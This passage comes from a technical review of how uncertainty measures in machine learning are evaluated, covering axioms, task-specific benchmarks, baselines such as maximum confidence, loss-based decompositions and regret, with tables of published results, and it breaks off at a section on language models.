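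Too little training pressure causes the opposite problem. When a linear model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and each ensemble member ends up at one near its random starting point. Young shows that the variance of the members' predictions is then proportional to the variance of the starting weights, so it matches the true epistemic variance only if the programmer happened to choose the right starting variance.

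### Do measures that satisfy more axioms work better?

Hüllermeier and colleagues conclude from their own tests that the axioms matter in practice. They trained random forests on nine two-class data sets, obtained an interval of probabilities for each case, and let the system decline the most uncertain cases. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits of the data. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose well with all but two of the measures. Those two are obtained by subtraction and satisfy fewer of the axioms.

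One of the two measures defines the epistemic part as the highest entropy in the interval minus the lowest. This gives 0.72 bits for the interval from 0 to 0.2 and 0.03 bits for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. A system that uses this measure declines cases where one class is clearly more likely and answers cases that are close to a coin toss. The other measure subtracts the width of the interval from the highest entropy to get the aleatoric part. It therefore assigns zero aleatoric uncertainty to complete ignorance, and a system that uses it answers those cases first.

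These failures support the axioms, but a third measure, the lowest entropy in the interval, counts against them. It performed well even though it can fall when the interval grows, which breaks the rule about growing sets. Hüllermeier and colleagues argue that the rule shouldn't apply to this measure, because it is a lower bound on the real amount of chance, and a lower bound should fall as knowledge gets worse. Their argument is reasonable, but it also means that counting satisfied axioms is a poor way to choose a measure.

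For second-order distributions, satisfying A5 has made little difference. In their 2023 and 2024 papers, Sale and colleagues used ensembles of five networks to detect images from a different source than the training data, and averaged over five runs:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | 0.895 | 0.882 |
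| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.760 | 0.761 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | New photographs (CIFAR10.2) | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Mutual information did slightly better on the first two pairs, and the measures were practically tied on the others. When the researchers let the system decline uncertain cases instead, the two families again gave almost the same accuracy. The researchers say they aimed to show that the variance-based measures are competitive, not better. The distance paper contains no experiments.

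By the approximation above, mutual information is the variance divided by a factor that depends only on the average prediction, so the two rank most inputs alike and similar results are expected. Moving the belief about the coin changed mutual information by about a tenth, whereas the difference of entropies that failed in the credal tests changed more than twentyfold between two equally wide intervals. An axiom probably matters in practice when a measure violates it badly enough to change which cases a system declines.

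## Judging a measure by five practical tasks

Bouvier and colleagues start from what people want to do with uncertainty scores rather than from axioms. They argue that researchers test their methods inconsistently because nobody has made clear what the scores are for. Their 2022 opinion paper names five tasks that a good score should help with and compares existing methods with simple alternatives on each.

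Their survey of eight papers from 2017 to 2021 supports the complaint. Five tested calibration, four tested whether a system could hand difficult cases to an expert, and three tested whether it could detect unfamiliar inputs. None tested all three. The papers also differed in what they counted as a change in the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues left a class out of the training set, while Ovadia and colleagues rotated digits and blurred photographs. Malinin and colleagues trained on snow-free weather records from before April 2019 and tested on snowy ones from after July.

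### The tasks and their metrics

- Deferral, which Bouvier and colleagues call retention: the system hands the most uncertain cases to an expert who always answers correctly. The metric is the area under the curve of the F1 score against the share of cases handed over. F1 is high when the system finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.
- Error detection: the score should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The metric is AUROC.
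- Out-of-distribution detection: the score should be higher for inputs from a new source than for familiar ones. The metric is again AUROC, with the source of the input as the label.
- Shift detection: a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the scores of a whole batch of new cases with the scores on the test set, and looks for any difference between the two distributions. The metric is the share of 100 resampled shifted batches in which it finds one at the 5% level.
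- Predicting a drop in performance: someone sets a threshold so that the share of test cases above it equals the error rate on the test set. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the predicted error rate. The metric is the average gap between the predicted drop and the real one.

In the running example, handing over the four least confident answers raises accuracy from 60% to 100% with measure B, to 84% on average with C and to 76% with A. The generalized risk from the section on selective prediction is the number of remaining errors divided by the total number of cases, so the area under the deferral curve would be 1 − AUGRC if the curve used accuracy instead of F1.

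Measure B can predict a drop in performance. Any threshold between its two uncertainty values, 0.01 and 0.10, puts 40% of the answers above it, which matches the error rate. If seven of the next ten answers then have an uncertainty of 0.10, the predicted error rate is 70%. Measure A can't predict the drop because it gives every answer the same uncertainty.

Like AUROC, the other metrics depend only on the order of the scores. None of the five tasks therefore tests calibration, and B's overconfidence in its wrong answers does not worsen its results.

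### A simple rival for each task

A paper may show that an ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs without checking whether an ordinary anomaly detector does it better. Bouvier and colleagues therefore compare every score with a simple baseline made for the task. For deferral, error detection and performance drops, they use the maximum-confidence baseline. For the two tasks about unfamiliar data, they use the average distance from a case to its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, which doesn't involve the model.

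They also compare only scores for the same model. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) points out that AUROC for error detection isn't comparable across models that make different errors. AUROC for out-of-distribution detection usually is comparable, because every model has to separate the same two groups of inputs. Adversarial attacks are an exception because they alter the inputs differently for each model.

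Ashukha and colleagues found a similar problem with the log score, which depends heavily on a model's temperature. In one of their ImageNet comparisons, an ensemble that averaged its predictions over altered copies of each image scored worse than a plain ensemble, but scored better once each had its best temperature. The same adjustment removed much of the apparent advantage of Bayesian networks over ordinary ones. To choose the temperature fairly, they tuned it on one half of the test set, scored the model on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits.

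They then asked how many independently trained networks one would have to average to match each more elaborate ensembling method. Most popular techniques averaged dozens of predictions but only matched an ensemble of a few networks. So a baseline should get the same tuning as the method it competes with, and the method should justify the computation it uses.

### Results on seven data sets

Bouvier and colleagues used seven tabular data sets on subjects such as income, credit card defaults, heart disease and forest cover. Each has two classes. Two of the data sets originally had more, so they merged all the classes except the largest into one. The four ordinary models were logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting trees and a small neural network. The other two models, an ensemble of ten small neural networks and a version of gradient boosting called CatBoost, estimate their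 own uncertainty. Each result is an average over the data sets and ten random seeds.

They also added two methods that work with any model. Isotonic calibration replaces the model's probabilities with observed frequencies, using a step function that never decreases. Conformal prediction supplies several scores. The best at finding errors was a p-value, which compares how well the predicted class fits the case with how well it fits cases known to belong to that class. The table shows the results for the ensemble. Lower values are better only in the last column.

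| Score | Deferral | Error detection | Out-of-distribution | Shift | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.955 | 0.798 | 0.506 | 0.899 | 0.056 |
| Aleatoric | 0.955 | 0.796 | 0.470 | 0.893 | 0.092 |
| Epistemic | 0.947 | 0.748 | 0.579 | 0.932 | 0.092 |
| Isotonic calibration | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.500 | 0.824 | 0.070 |
| Conformal p-value | 0.947 | 0.725 | 0.506 | 0.749 | 0.056 |
| Simple baseline | 0.955 | 0.798 | 0.639 | 0.956 | 0.056 |

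No score beat the maximum-confidence baseline at deferral or error detection with any of the six models. The conformal p-value predicted performance drops slightly better for logistic regression, with an average gap of 0.075 compared with 0.080. The nearest-neighbour baseline did best on both tasks involving unfamiliar data, and the ensemble's epistemic score came closest.

Bouvier and colleagues recommend the simple baselines for these tasks and say their findings call into question "the very rationale of why we quantify uncertainty". Jaeger and colleagues found maximum confidence similarly hard to outperform in image classification.

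### Why some of the ties had to happen

With two classes, entropy and maximum confidence always rank cases in the same order, because both measures fall as the higher probability rises from 0.5 to 1. When the higher probability is 0.7, the entropy is 0.88 bits and the maximum-confidence uncertainty is 0.3. At 0.9, they are 0.47 bits and 0.1. The two measures can disagree only when there are three or more classes, as they did on the photographs of cats, dogs and foxes.

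The ensemble's total uncertainty is normally the entropy of its average prediction, and the baseline uses the highest probability in that same average, so the two scores had to tie at 0.955, 0.798 and 0.056. CatBoost's total uncertainty also tied with its baseline on all three tasks. The baseline already uses the average of ten networks, so these ties don't show that ensembles are unnecessary. It is better to compare the ensemble with the single network on the deferral score, which reflects accuracy as well as ranking and can therefore be used to compare whole systems. The ensemble scored 0.955 and the single network 0.953, which is a small gain for roughly ten times the training.

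Isotonic calibration could also do little to improve the ranking. Among cases that get the same predicted class before and after calibration, it can create ties but can't reverse the order. It can reverse the order of cases with different predicted classes. For example, if it changes a 60% probability of default to 80% and a 30% probability to 35%, confidence in the two predictions goes from 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.65. Such a reversal would help if the model were too cautious about one class and overconfident about the other. In the benchmark, calibration instead lowered every model's AUROC for error detection by 0.004 to 0.010, perhaps because of the ties.

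The conformal p-value did clearly worse than the baseline at error detection, by 0.049 to 0.075. One likely reason is that it compares each case with members of the predicted class. If a model rarely gives a high probability to a rare class, a prediction of 0.6 may be typical for real members of that class and get a high p-value, even though 40% of such predictions are wrong. The result is good evidence against using the p-value to find errors, but not against using conformal prediction to produce sets with a stated coverage, which none of the five tasks measures.

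Two of the metrics also lack a reference point. For deferral, suppose a model is right in 85% of cases and we use accuracy instead of F1. Handing over cases at random then scores 0.925, and handing them over in a perfect order scores 0.989. A difference of 0.008, like the one between the ensemble's total and epistemic scores, is about an eighth of that range. For performance drops, the obvious simple baseline is to predict no drop. Bouvier and colleagues don't report how well that baseline does, so it's hard to tell whether an average gap of 0.056 is good.

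### What there was to detect

To make out-of-distribution data, Bouvier and colleagues split each data set on one column and then removed that column. In the income data, men were the familiar group and women were the new one. The new group was students in the bank data and action games in the video game data.

A detector can only use the differences that remain in the other columns. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), which also shows that different tasks call for different scores, notes that the best possible detector ranks inputs by how much more common they are in the new group than in the familiar one. Suppose the only remaining column records whether someone works full time, and that 60% of the men and 50% of the women do. The best possible AUROC is then 0.55. Nobody knows the best possible AUROC for the seven real splits, so 0.579 could be poor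 or close to the limit of what the ensemble's inputs allow. If the baseline's 0.639 is a fair result, that limit must be higher than 0.579.

Bouvier and colleagues describe the baseline as the distance to neighbours "with same label" and say it is independent of the model, so the label can't be the model's prediction. If it is the true label of the new case, the baseline used information that a deployed system wouldn't have.

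It is also unclear whether a good uncertainty measure should separate these groups. With logistic regression and the single neural network, every score had an AUROC below 0.5, which means the models' predictions were usually more certain for the new group. That greater certainty may have been justified, because if fewer women than men have incomes near the cutoff between the two classes, the women should be easier to classify. The best detector depends only on how common each input is, not on how hard it is to label, which helps explain why a distance computed without the model could perform best.

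A measure can also do well at shift detection when its scores are nearly useless for individual cases. With the single network, isotonic calibration detected 81% of the shifted batches despite an AUROC of only 0.459 for individual cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference in either direction, so a measure can pass by assigning lower uncertainty to the new data. The test can also detect a small difference if the batch is large enough.

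Later work gives reason to treat these results with caution. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that whoever constructs the unfamiliar examples also shapes the task. In a study of fetal ultrasound, *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), networks trained to recognise the scanner were the best at detecting unfamiliar images. But when the aim was to avoid errors in identifying the anatomical view, they did worse than networks trained for that purpose.

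Bouvier and colleagues call their benchmark an example, ask for more data sets and tasks, and note that it covers only two-class problems. They had planned to create artificial changes for shift detection and performance drops, but reused the out-of-distribution splits for both. The strongest result, that neither isotonic calibration nor the conformal scores helped to find a model's errors, therefore applies only to two-class problems with tabular data.

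### Writing requirements for one application

Writing requirements for a single application is another way to make them clear. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical factory where an image model inspects products and passes doubtful ones to a person. The manufacturer might require that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect, and that the model inspect as many as possible without human help.

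They propose five steps:

1. Collect the needs in plain words, and describe the inputs on which the uncertainty estimates must work. This range is usually wider than the model's own, because the estimates should warn people when an input is outside it.
2. Turn each measurable need into an acceptance criterion, which consists of a kind of data, a measure of quality and a threshold.
3. Choose a method that seems able to meet the criteria.
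4. Decide how thoroughly to test each criterion, and on what sort of data.
5. Run the tests and decide whether the method passes.

To help with the second step, they sort requirements into ten categories. Three concern the quality of the estimates: calibration overall, calibration on particular inputs, and success at practical tasks. Bouvier and colleagues' five tasks would all belong to that last category. Other categories include the evidence behind a method, how much computation it needs, and whether it makes the model less accurate.

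This approach has its clearest advantage in the choice of test data. Sicking and colleagues give the example of an automated car that should overtake a cyclist only if it is highly certain of keeping at least a metre away. The test data should then show mostly city streets, with at least one cyclist close to the car. Good average results on motorways would not count, and evaluators would not need to create an artificial unfamiliar group by splitting a table on gender.

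The threshold is harder to justify. An engineer may know the highest acceptable rate of collisions, but has to work out what it implies for one of the several networks in the car. Sicking and colleagues call this "an inevitably qualitative process". They also warn that a system can meet every criterion without meeting the need the criteria were written to serve, and suggest that several experts write criteria independently.

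Criteria written for one factory don't help researchers compare methods across applications, but the two approaches work well together. A threshold shows whether a method is good enough, and comparing it with a simple baseline shows whether it was necessary. If maximum confidence already keeps defects below 1 in 10,000 and sends few products to the inspectors, the factory has little reason to train an ensemble.

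Standards bodies have started to write more general lists of requirements. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a German specification for uncertainty in machine learning, has twelve headings for requirements and recommendations. They include calibration and overconfidence, but none mentions ranking or error detection. Its examples are a landing drone and traffic sign recognition. BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a proposal for an international specification, cites the need for "objectively verifiable criteria".

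### Baselines in later benchmarks

Later benchmarks have only partly adopted the idea of task-specific baselines. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses two tasks, selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection. *High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) compares large pretrained models for tabular data with gradient boosting and older methods on 112 data sets, many more than Bouvier and colleagues used. The pretrained models predicted best, but their conformal sets had lower conditional coverage than those of gradient boosting. The simple baselines in this study were other predictive models rather than other uncertainty scores.

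The benchmark in *probly* includes an ordinary single network as a baseline. In selective prediction on ImageNet, this network had an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.927, close to the best result of 0.935 from a deep ensemble. It did worse at detecting images very different from the training data, with an AUROC of 0.779 against 0.828 for the best method, but the single network's uncertainty isn't designed for that task. The benchmark's out-of-distribution tables don't include a nearest-neighbour detector, so they can't show whether the result from the seven tabular data sets also holds for images.

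The baselines in *probly* are much more informative for active learning, where a system chooses which cases people should label next. One baseline chooses cases at random, and another, margin sampling, chooses those where the model's two highest probabilities are closest together. On one artificial data set, average accuracy as the labels accumulated was 0.875 for an ordinary network with random choice and 0.890 with margin sampling. The best method for representing epistemic uncertainty reached 0.864. On CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble scored 0.843, compared with 0.815 for an ordinary network with margin sampling. But ensembles that chose cases at random also scored 0.815, so most of their advantage came from better predictions rather than better choices of what to label.

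## Whether one measure can serve every task

In tests by Bouvier and colleagues, no score beat maximum confidence at finding a model's errors, while distance from the training data was best at identifying unfamiliar inputs. Perhaps the best score differed between the two tasks only because today's estimates are poor. A measure that accurately captured what a model hasn't learned should be high on unfamiliar inputs, on answers that are likely to be wrong, and on cases whose labels would improve the model most. Developers could then build one measure for every purpose, and evaluators could test it on whichever task was easiest to run.

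### Nineteen methods, thirteen tasks

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using all nineteen on CIFAR-10 and eighteen on ImageNet, with five training runs each. Many of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so they tried fourteen ways of reducing it to a single number and kept the best.

On ImageNet, different methods did best at different tasks:

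- Spotting corrupted images: the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.
- Giving wrong answers more uncertainty than right ones: two evidential methods, which train a network to output a second-order distribution directly.
- Calibration: temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights of the last layer. Both had been no better than a plain network at ranking errors.

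The evidential methods lost their lead in selective prediction because their answers were less accurate. Almost every other method scored about the same on that task, and few beat the plain network. The exception, the Mahalanobis method, was poor at finding errors on ordinary images. Its success with corrupted images should be partly discounted because it was the only method trained on corruptions of the same strength as the test, and its advantage vanished when the corruptions became one step stronger.

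Mucsányi and colleagues also examined splitting entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the two parts ranked images almost the same way, with rank correlations of 0.78 or more for all twelve methods that allow the split. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this accounts for at most 0.45. When they instead paired the Mahalanobis score with the plain network's uncertainty, the correlation was only 0.15, and they suggest combining separate specialized estimators in this way.

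Even for a single task, the best method may change with the dataset. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the correlation between the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less.

These results count against the existing methods, but a perfect estimate might still do well at every task. Ruling that out requires working out what a perfect estimate would be for each task.

### Building a measure from a loss

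Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, treat total uncertainty as an expected penalty, or loss, as in the earlier defence of adding the parts. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that learning the true probabilities would remove on average, and aleatoric uncertainty is the rest. Each choice of loss gives its own three measures:

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
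|---|---|---|---|
| Log | H(θ̄) | E[H(θ)] | E[Σ θ_k ln(θ_k/θ̄_k)] |
| Brier | 1 − Σ θ̄_k² | E[1 − Σ θ_k²] | E[Σ (θ_k − θ̄_k)²] |
| Zero-one | 1 − max θ̄_k | E[1 − max θ_k] | E[max θ_k − θ_m] |

θ_k is the probability of class k, H is entropy, and m is the class that the average prediction favours. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The log row gives the entropy split, the Brier row gives the variance split, and the total in the last row is the maximum-confidence baseline. The epistemic measure in that row is new, and it is zero whenever every plausible prediction favours the same class, however much the predictions differ otherwise.

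Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies two photographs. The networks give the first photograph cat probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, so both answer "cat". They give the second 0.45 and 0.60, so their answers differ.

| Epistemic uncertainty | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks agree (0.55, 0.99) | 0.167 | 0.097 | 0 |
| Networks disagree (0.45, 0.60) | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.050 |

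The log and Brier measures assign much higher uncertainty to the photograph on which the networks agree than to the other photograph, and the zero-one measure reverses the order.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) extend the method to numerical predictions. When they made every forecast noisier without changing how far apart the forecasts' means were, the epistemic measures based on squared error stayed the same, but most of the others fell.

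### Matching the loss to the task

In a later paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove that total uncertainty suits abstention when it is built from the same loss used for evaluation. The evaluation uses AURC, with any loss allowed in place of the error count. AURC gives the most weight to the most certain answers, so the best order puts the answers with the smallest expected loss first. The true expected loss is unknown, but the system's total uncertainty is an estimate of it.

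Which of the two animal photographs the system should decline first therefore depends on how the evaluator scores answers. The classifier gave cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one photograph, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the other. If the evaluator counts wrong answers, the system should decline the photograph with the top probability of 0.6 first, as the maximum-confidence baseline implies. If the evaluator uses the log score, the system should decline the other one first, as entropy implies.

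The measured gains are smaller than you might expect from the theorem. The table shows the area under the loss curve for a random forest that predicts forest cover, where lower is better. Each row is a loss the evaluator might use, and each column is a measure of total uncertainty.

| Evaluator's loss | Log measure | Brier measure | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
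| Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

Only the zero-one row shows a clear gain from matching. In the other two rows, a measure built from a different loss did slightly better, but by less than the variation between runs. On a second dataset, of poker hands, the zero-one measure's lead over the Brier measure in the zero-one row was only 0.003. With two classes, matching can't help, because all three totals rank cases identically.

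Replacing total uncertainty with its epistemic part did more harm, raising the area from 0.204 to 0.233 in the zero-one row. Researchers often judge epistemic measures by how well abstention works with them, but the proof suggests that this is the wrong test.

The paper has experiments on unfamiliar inputs but no theorem. Of the three epistemic measures, the log version, mutual information, had the highest AUROC in all 23 combinations of datasets and methods. When an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 was tested with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROCs were 0.872 for log, 0.868 for Brier and 0.776 for zero-one. The gap between log and Brier was sometimes far larger on ImageNet, where dropout gave 0.969 for log and 0.580 for Brier on house numbers. One likely reason is that ImageNet has a thousand classes. When a prediction spreads over hundreds of them, each probability is tiny,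 and so are the squared differences between them.

Active learning gave a third result. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier ran 50 rounds of labelling and retraining on each of six image collections. On handwritten digits, they started with 100 labels and added 100 per round. They report that models learned most from a given number of labels when the zero-one measure was used to choose which images to label. Their explanation is that a label is most useful where plausible predictions disagree about the answer, as with the second photograph in the ensemble example.

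Later CIFAR-10 results from Paplhám and colleagues support this only weakly. Among nine methods whose epistemic estimate depends on the loss, the zero-one version of that estimate gave the best average accuracy for seven, but mostly by less than 0.01. For six of the nine, the zero-one version of total or aleatoric uncertainty did even better.

### Regret

If a model's probabilities are wrong, some of its expected loss is avoidable. Paplhám and colleagues call the avoidable part regret. For an input x,

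E*(x) = T*(x) − A*(x),

where T* is the model's true expected loss, or risk, and A* is the expected loss of the best possible predictor, which knows the true probabilities. (Kleinberg and colleagues used the same word for a comparison with the base rate.) Mutual information is the log-loss regret that a Bayesian model expects on average, given its belief. The true regret may be quite different if the belief is wrong.

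Regret also depends on the loss. If the true probability of cat is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under Brier loss. It is zero under zero-one loss, because "cat" is still the best answer.

An evaluator can test an uncertainty score by accepting answers from most to least certain and plotting their average regret against coverage. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area under this regret-coverage curve so that the best possible order scores 0 and a random order scores 1.

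A system may decline different inputs depending on whether it ranks them by risk or by regret. Suppose one image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the model correctly gives each 50%. Its risk is 0.69 nats and its regret is zero. Another image is certainly a cat, but the model gives cat only 55%, so risk and regret are both 0.60 nats. A system designed to avoid losses should decline the ambiguous image first, while one designed to avoid regret should first decline the image that is certainly a cat.

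Which measure is better depends on what happens to a declined case. If it goes to an expert who always knows the answer, the expert removes all the risk of error, so the ambiguous image should go first. If the expert knows only the true probabilities, sending the ambiguous image doesn't reduce the risk, because the expert would also say 50%.

### The ideal score for each task

Paplhám and colleagues set out the best possible score for each common test of epistemic uncertainty:

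| Task | Ideal score |
|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | p_new(x) / p_familiar(x) |
| Active learning, one label | R(D) − E[R(D with x labelled)] |
| Abstention to limit risk | T*(x) = A*(x) + E*(x) |
| Abstention to limit regret | E*(x) |

The first score, the density ratio, is the ideal detector from the previous section, and it doesn't involve the labels or the model's predictions. The second score, the expected error reduction, is how much one more label should lower R(D), the average risk over all inputs of a model trained on the data D. A strange input may have high regret but low expected error reduction, because correcting the model there would improve its predictions on almost no other inputs. If the aim is instead to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters from one label, the ideal score is mutual information.

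In one artificial example, each of these quantities has an exact value. The task is to predict a curve that swings rapidly on the left, has few training points in the middle and is very noisy on the right. Each ideal score selects a fifth of the inputs. The score for limiting risk mostly selects inputs from the noisy part, the score for regret selects those where the fitted curve is wrong, and the density ratio selects those in the gap in the training data. Of the inputs selected for risk or regret, 26% are selected for both. When risk is paired with any of the other tasks, the overlap is at most 1%.

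This is the best evidence against using one score for every task, since no improvement in estimation would make the scores agree. The example was deliberately extreme, though. In real data, the rare inputs might also be the noisy and badly predicted ones, and one score could then work well for every task.

### When both risk and regret have limits

The two abstention tasks are more closely related. Suppose a system should answer as many questions as possible while keeping both the average risk and the average regret of its answers below set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, if no inputs tie, it should accept an input when

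(1 − λ)A*(x) + λE*(x) ≤ τ,

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between ½ and 1.

The main idea of the proof is to give each limit a price. Accepting an input earns one unit of coverage and costs ν for each unit of risk and μ for each unit of regret. The input is worth accepting if ν(A* + E*) + μE* is less than 1, or equivalently if

νA* + (ν + μ)E* < 1.

Epistemic uncertainty never gets less weight than aleatoric uncertainty, because regret is also part of risk. Dividing by 2ν + μ makes the weights add up to one. λ is ½ if only the risk limit matters, in which case the rule uses total uncertainty, and 1 if only the regret limit matters. For the two images above, the system should decline the ambiguous image first when λ is below about 0.54 and the clear cat first when λ is higher.

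So a pair of accurate numbers, one aleatoric and one epistemic, would serve every task in this family, even though a single number can't.

### How fourteen methods ranked

Computing regret requires true probabilities, which ordinary datasets don't have. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used images that several people had labelled and treated the share of people choosing each label as its true probability. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also used eight image collections covering subjects such as plankton and trees, and a set of faces whose ages people had guessed.

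The table shows how some of the fourteen methods ranked on CIFAR-10H, with each method's epistemic estimate as the score. Risk and regret use log loss.

| Method | Unfamiliar inputs | Active learning | Risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| DDU (density of image features) | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG (samples weights seen in training) | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
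| Bayesian neural network | 9 | 14 | 3 | 4 |

Across all fourteen methods, the regret ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with both the ranking for detecting unfamiliar images (here from CIFAR-100) and the active-learning ranking. Chance in training doesn't explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from different training runs had a correlation of 0.93. On the eight smaller collections, DDU was the best on average at detecting unfamiliar images but fourteenth of fifteen at ordering answers by regret.

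A method can rank first for regret and still have a lot of it, because the rescaled area depends on how well the method orders its own regrets, regardless of their size. Before rescaling, the evidential network had the largest area of the fourteen methods, at 0.81 nats compared with 0.11 for SWAG. Someone choosing a whole system should look at the area before rescaling, for the same reason that accuracy has to count in selective prediction.

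Paplhám and colleagues also used the true regret as the score for active learning, which is what a perfect epistemic measure of this kind would supply. On seven of the smaller collections, ordinary scores from the same network led to better accuracy than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. With one label per training image, true regret did worse than random choice on six of the seven. True regret did better on faces. When the networks learned from the full set of age guesses, it beat random choice for all fourteen methods, although a method's own epistemic or total estimate beat it for ten of them. With one label per face, true regret beat the method's own epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen, but for one method it led to an average error of 26.9 years, compared with 7.3 for random choice.

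Active learning is a doubtful test of whether an uncertainty measure detects regret. Across 31 ways of choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label for the same network, higher accuracy usually came with lower log-loss regret (a correlation of 0.76). But accuracy had a correlation of only 0.17 with how well the models' uncertainty ranked images by that regret.

The methods ranked almost identically by risk and by regret on CIFAR-10H, with a correlation of 0.96, because about 69% of the risk there was regret. In one collection of tree photographs, with networks trained on the full set of people's labels, regret made up only 23% of the risk and the correlation fell to 0.25. Separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates should help most when the two rankings differ this much, but the best weighted mix of a method's two estimates was typically only 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate.

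These data also weaken the case that a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is a failure. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret had a correlation of 0.87, so good estimates of them ought to be correlated too. The ImageNet results are harder to explain this way if Mucsányi and colleagues are right that a correlation of at most 0.45 was unavoidable there.

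### Is disagreement between people a fair stand-in?

The regret rankings depend on the assumption that people's labels reveal the true probabilities. Sampling error is one problem. If an image is truly a 50/50 case, a model that predicts exactly 50% will still appear to have regret, because 50 people rarely split evenly. The average error is about 0.01 nats with 50 labels and 0.05 with ten. These errors are small compared with the average regret of 0.34 nats for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, but they could matter for the collections with fewer labels.

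Annotators can also agree and be wrong, which more labels wouldn't fix. If every annotator mistakes one species of plankton for another, a model that identifies it correctly will have a very high measured regret. People may also disagree because they are careless or the picture is small, but neither makes the animal's species a matter of chance. The same objection applies to Mucsányi and colleagues, who used disagreement between annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty.

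The CIFAR-10 networks were also trained on one official label per image, so some of their measured regret may arise because those labels differ from the annotators' opinions. Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge that the regret they measure has causes other than a shortage of data, such as the type of model and its training.

The stand-in is much better for the faces because the task there is to predict how old people think someone looks, so their guesses are the right target by definition. On the faces, the regret ranking agreed moderately with the rankings for unfamiliar inputs (correlations of 0.64 and 0.47) but not with the ranking for active learning (−0.08). So the conflict with active learning appears even where the stand-in is fair, but the near-total conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs may be partly specific to the other datasets. The ideal scores don't depend on annotators.

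### Keeping the whole distribution

Someone who wants one measure to serve every task could accept that no single number is enough and propose keeping the whole second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the true probabilities. Each user could then compute the number they need. This works for abstention, because anyone with that distribution and a loss can compute the expected risk, the expected regret or a weighted mix of the two.

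A measure computed only from the second-order distribution for a single input doesn't work for active learning. Suppose a model has exactly the same second-order distribution for two plankton images, but one resembles thousands of other images and the other resembles none. Labelling the common kind would help far more, but the measure would give both images the same score. Active learning needs a distribution over whole models, which links predictions on different inputs. Even then, computing the expected error reduction exactly for 10,000 candidate images and ten classes would mean retraining the model 100,000 times to choose each image to label.

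For unfamiliar inputs, the ideal score depends on where the new inputs come from. Even a perfect belief about whole models would not contain that information, because it concerns only labels, so the inputs would need a separate model.

The distribution must also be accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* notes that the benefits of choosing the right measure depend on reasonably faithful second-order beliefs, which ordinary training doesn't reward.

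Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should name the decision their epistemic estimate is meant to support. That seems right, but researchers also need to name the loss, since regret rankings on CIFAR-10H correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 across different losses. The deep ensemble is still a reasonable default for someone who must choose a system before knowing its use. On CIFAR-10H it was the most accurate of the fourteen methods, the best at active learning and at detecting CIFAR-100 images, and third for regret before rescaling.

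## Requirements for uncertainty in language models

The loss is harder to define when the answer is a sentence. Someone who asks a language model for the capital of Australia may get "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". These replies mean the same thing, but the model gives each wording its own probability, and a person or another program has to decide that all of them are right. Longer answers may not be simply right or wrong, since a summary can be accurate in nine sentences and false in the tenth.

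### Measures for free text

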